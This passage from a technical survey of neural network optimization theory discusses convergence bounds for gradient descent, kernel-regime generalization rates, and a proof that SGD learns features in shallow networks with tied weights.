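With a constant step size, this would make the smallest squared gradient fall like $1/T$. But the weights may grow, which shrinks the step size. Mu and Klabjan prove that $\|W_t\|^{2L-2}$ grows at most like $T^{(L-1)/L}$. The $T$ step sizes therefore add up to at least order $T\cdot T^{-(L-1)/L}=T^{1/L}$, which gives the stated rate.

The bound shrinks slowly for deep networks. Dividing it by ten takes 100 times as many steps with two layers and $10^{10}$ times as many with ten layers. The step size is also tiny. For four layers of width 512, a weight norm of 10 and all other constants equal to 1, it is below $10^{-15}$. In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan replaced the constants with a tunable number and used small batches.

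The gradient can vanish where the network has learned nothing. If the activation is zero at zero, as tanh is, and all the weights start at zero, the gradient is zero, so the network keeps outputting zero for every input. The theorem allows this start, and its conclusion holds from the first step. The gradient is also zero at bad local minima and saddle points.

The gradient can be small even at the start of learning. For one neuron with information exponent 3 and 10,000 inputs, the population gradient at a random start has a length of order $10^{-4}$. The squared length is about $10^{-8}$, although the neuron is barely aligned with the teacher's direction.

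The weights can also grow without bound while the loss stays high. Mu and Klabjan trained networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, with weights shared between layers. The two-layer network's loss fell quickly at first, then levelled off above the losses of the deeper networks. When they extended this run to 1,000 passes, the weights kept growing even after the loss seemed to have settled. They interpret this as convergence towards a stationary point at infinity.

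The theorem is about the training loss and holds for any labels, even random ones. Mu and Klabjan stress that their analysis, unlike proofs in the kernel regime, lets the weights move arbitrarily far. This allows feature learning but does not show that it occurs.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, prove the reverse: learning without feature learning. They train deep ReLU networks with plain gradient descent, or with SGD that reuses a fixed training set. The initial weights come in pairs that make the starting output zero, but there are no penalties or stages. With $n$ examples, the population loss comes within order

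$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)}$$

of the lowest possible value. Here $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the target and $\gamma$ the richness of the kernel's function space. For $\beta=1/2$ and $\gamma=1$, the bound falls like $1/\sqrt n$.

No method can achieve a better rate under the same assumptions, and the required width is polynomial in the depth, the input dimension and the number of examples. But the proof keeps the network close to its kernel approximation. Its guarantee matches those for kernel methods, so it does not overcome their limits on hierarchical targets.

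### Plain SGD that learns features

In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove feature learning for SGD that trains both layers of a network throughout. Training has no separate stages, and each step uses one new example and the ordinary squared loss without penalties. The assumptions about the data are still strong. The inputs are Gaussian, the teacher's $P$ neurons have orthonormal weight vectors, and their output weights $a_p$ are nonnegative. The activation is even and has information exponent $s>2$, which excludes the ReLU. $P$ can grow only as a small power of the dimension.

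The student also has an unusual form:

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^m\|v_k\|^2\,\sigma\Bigl(\frac{v_k}{\|v_k\|}\cdot x\Bigr).$$

Each neuron has a single trainable vector $v_k$. Its direction acts as the hidden weights and its squared length as the output weight, so the output weights are always positive. All the vectors start very short.

The case of one student neuron and one teacher neuron with output weight $a$ shows why a short start helps. Let $\rho$ be the overlap between their directions and $r=\|v\|^2$ the student's squared length. For half the squared loss, keeping only the lowest Hermite degree, population gradient flow gives

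$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=s\,c_s^2\,a\,\rho^{s-1}(1-\rho^2),\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}=4c_s^2\,r\,(a\rho^s-r).$$

The equation for $\rho$ does not contain $r$, so a very short neuron turns towards the teacher as fast as a long one. Its length grows little before it is nearly aligned. For $s=4$, dividing the two equations shows that $r$ has grown by a factor of only 2.3 when the overlap reaches 0.9. Very short student neurons therefore align with the teacher while they contribute almost nothing to the output, so they barely affect each other.

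Once a student neuron has aligned with a teacher neuron, the student's squared length rises quickly to $a$. The teacher neuron then no longer contributes to the error and stops attracting other student neurons. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, a deeper layer similarly removes its part of the label from the error, but here the effect is between neurons in the same layer.

This subtraction lets joint training use far fewer student neurons than layerwise training. An earlier layerwise analysis of the same targets trained the first layer with a correlation loss, which does not subtract what the network has already learned. That analysis needed $P^{\Omega(1/a_{\min})}$ student neurons, where $a_{\min}$ is the teacher's smallest output weight when the squared output weights sum to one. Joint training needs only about $P\log P$. For 100 teacher neurons with output weights proportional to $1/p$, this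 is about 460 student neurons, compared with $10^{256}$ for the layerwise analysis if the constant in the exponent is 1.

The number of examples needed is of order $d^{s-1}/a_{\min}^2$ times a polynomial in $P$, with the same dependence on $d$ as one-pass SGD on a single neuron. The student learns teacher neuron $p$ abruptly, after a time proportional to $d^{s/2-1}/a_p$. When the output weights are proportional to $1/p$, these abrupt gains are spread over time, and the total loss falls smoothly like $1/t$ until the student runs out of neurons. Ren, Nichani and colleagues propose this as a simple model of how large networks can improve smoothly overall even when individual skills appear suddenly.

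The guarantee applies only when the dimension $d$ is enormous. Even with two equal teacher neurons, six student neurons and a failure probability of 0.1, the formula requires $d$ to be of order $10^{24}$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Tying the weights of the two layers is the main departure from standard training. It would be harmless in a ReLU network that starts balanced, but the theorem does not cover ReLU networks. Ren, Nichani and colleagues expect a similar proof to work with separate output weights. The theorem also requires the initial weights to be very small.
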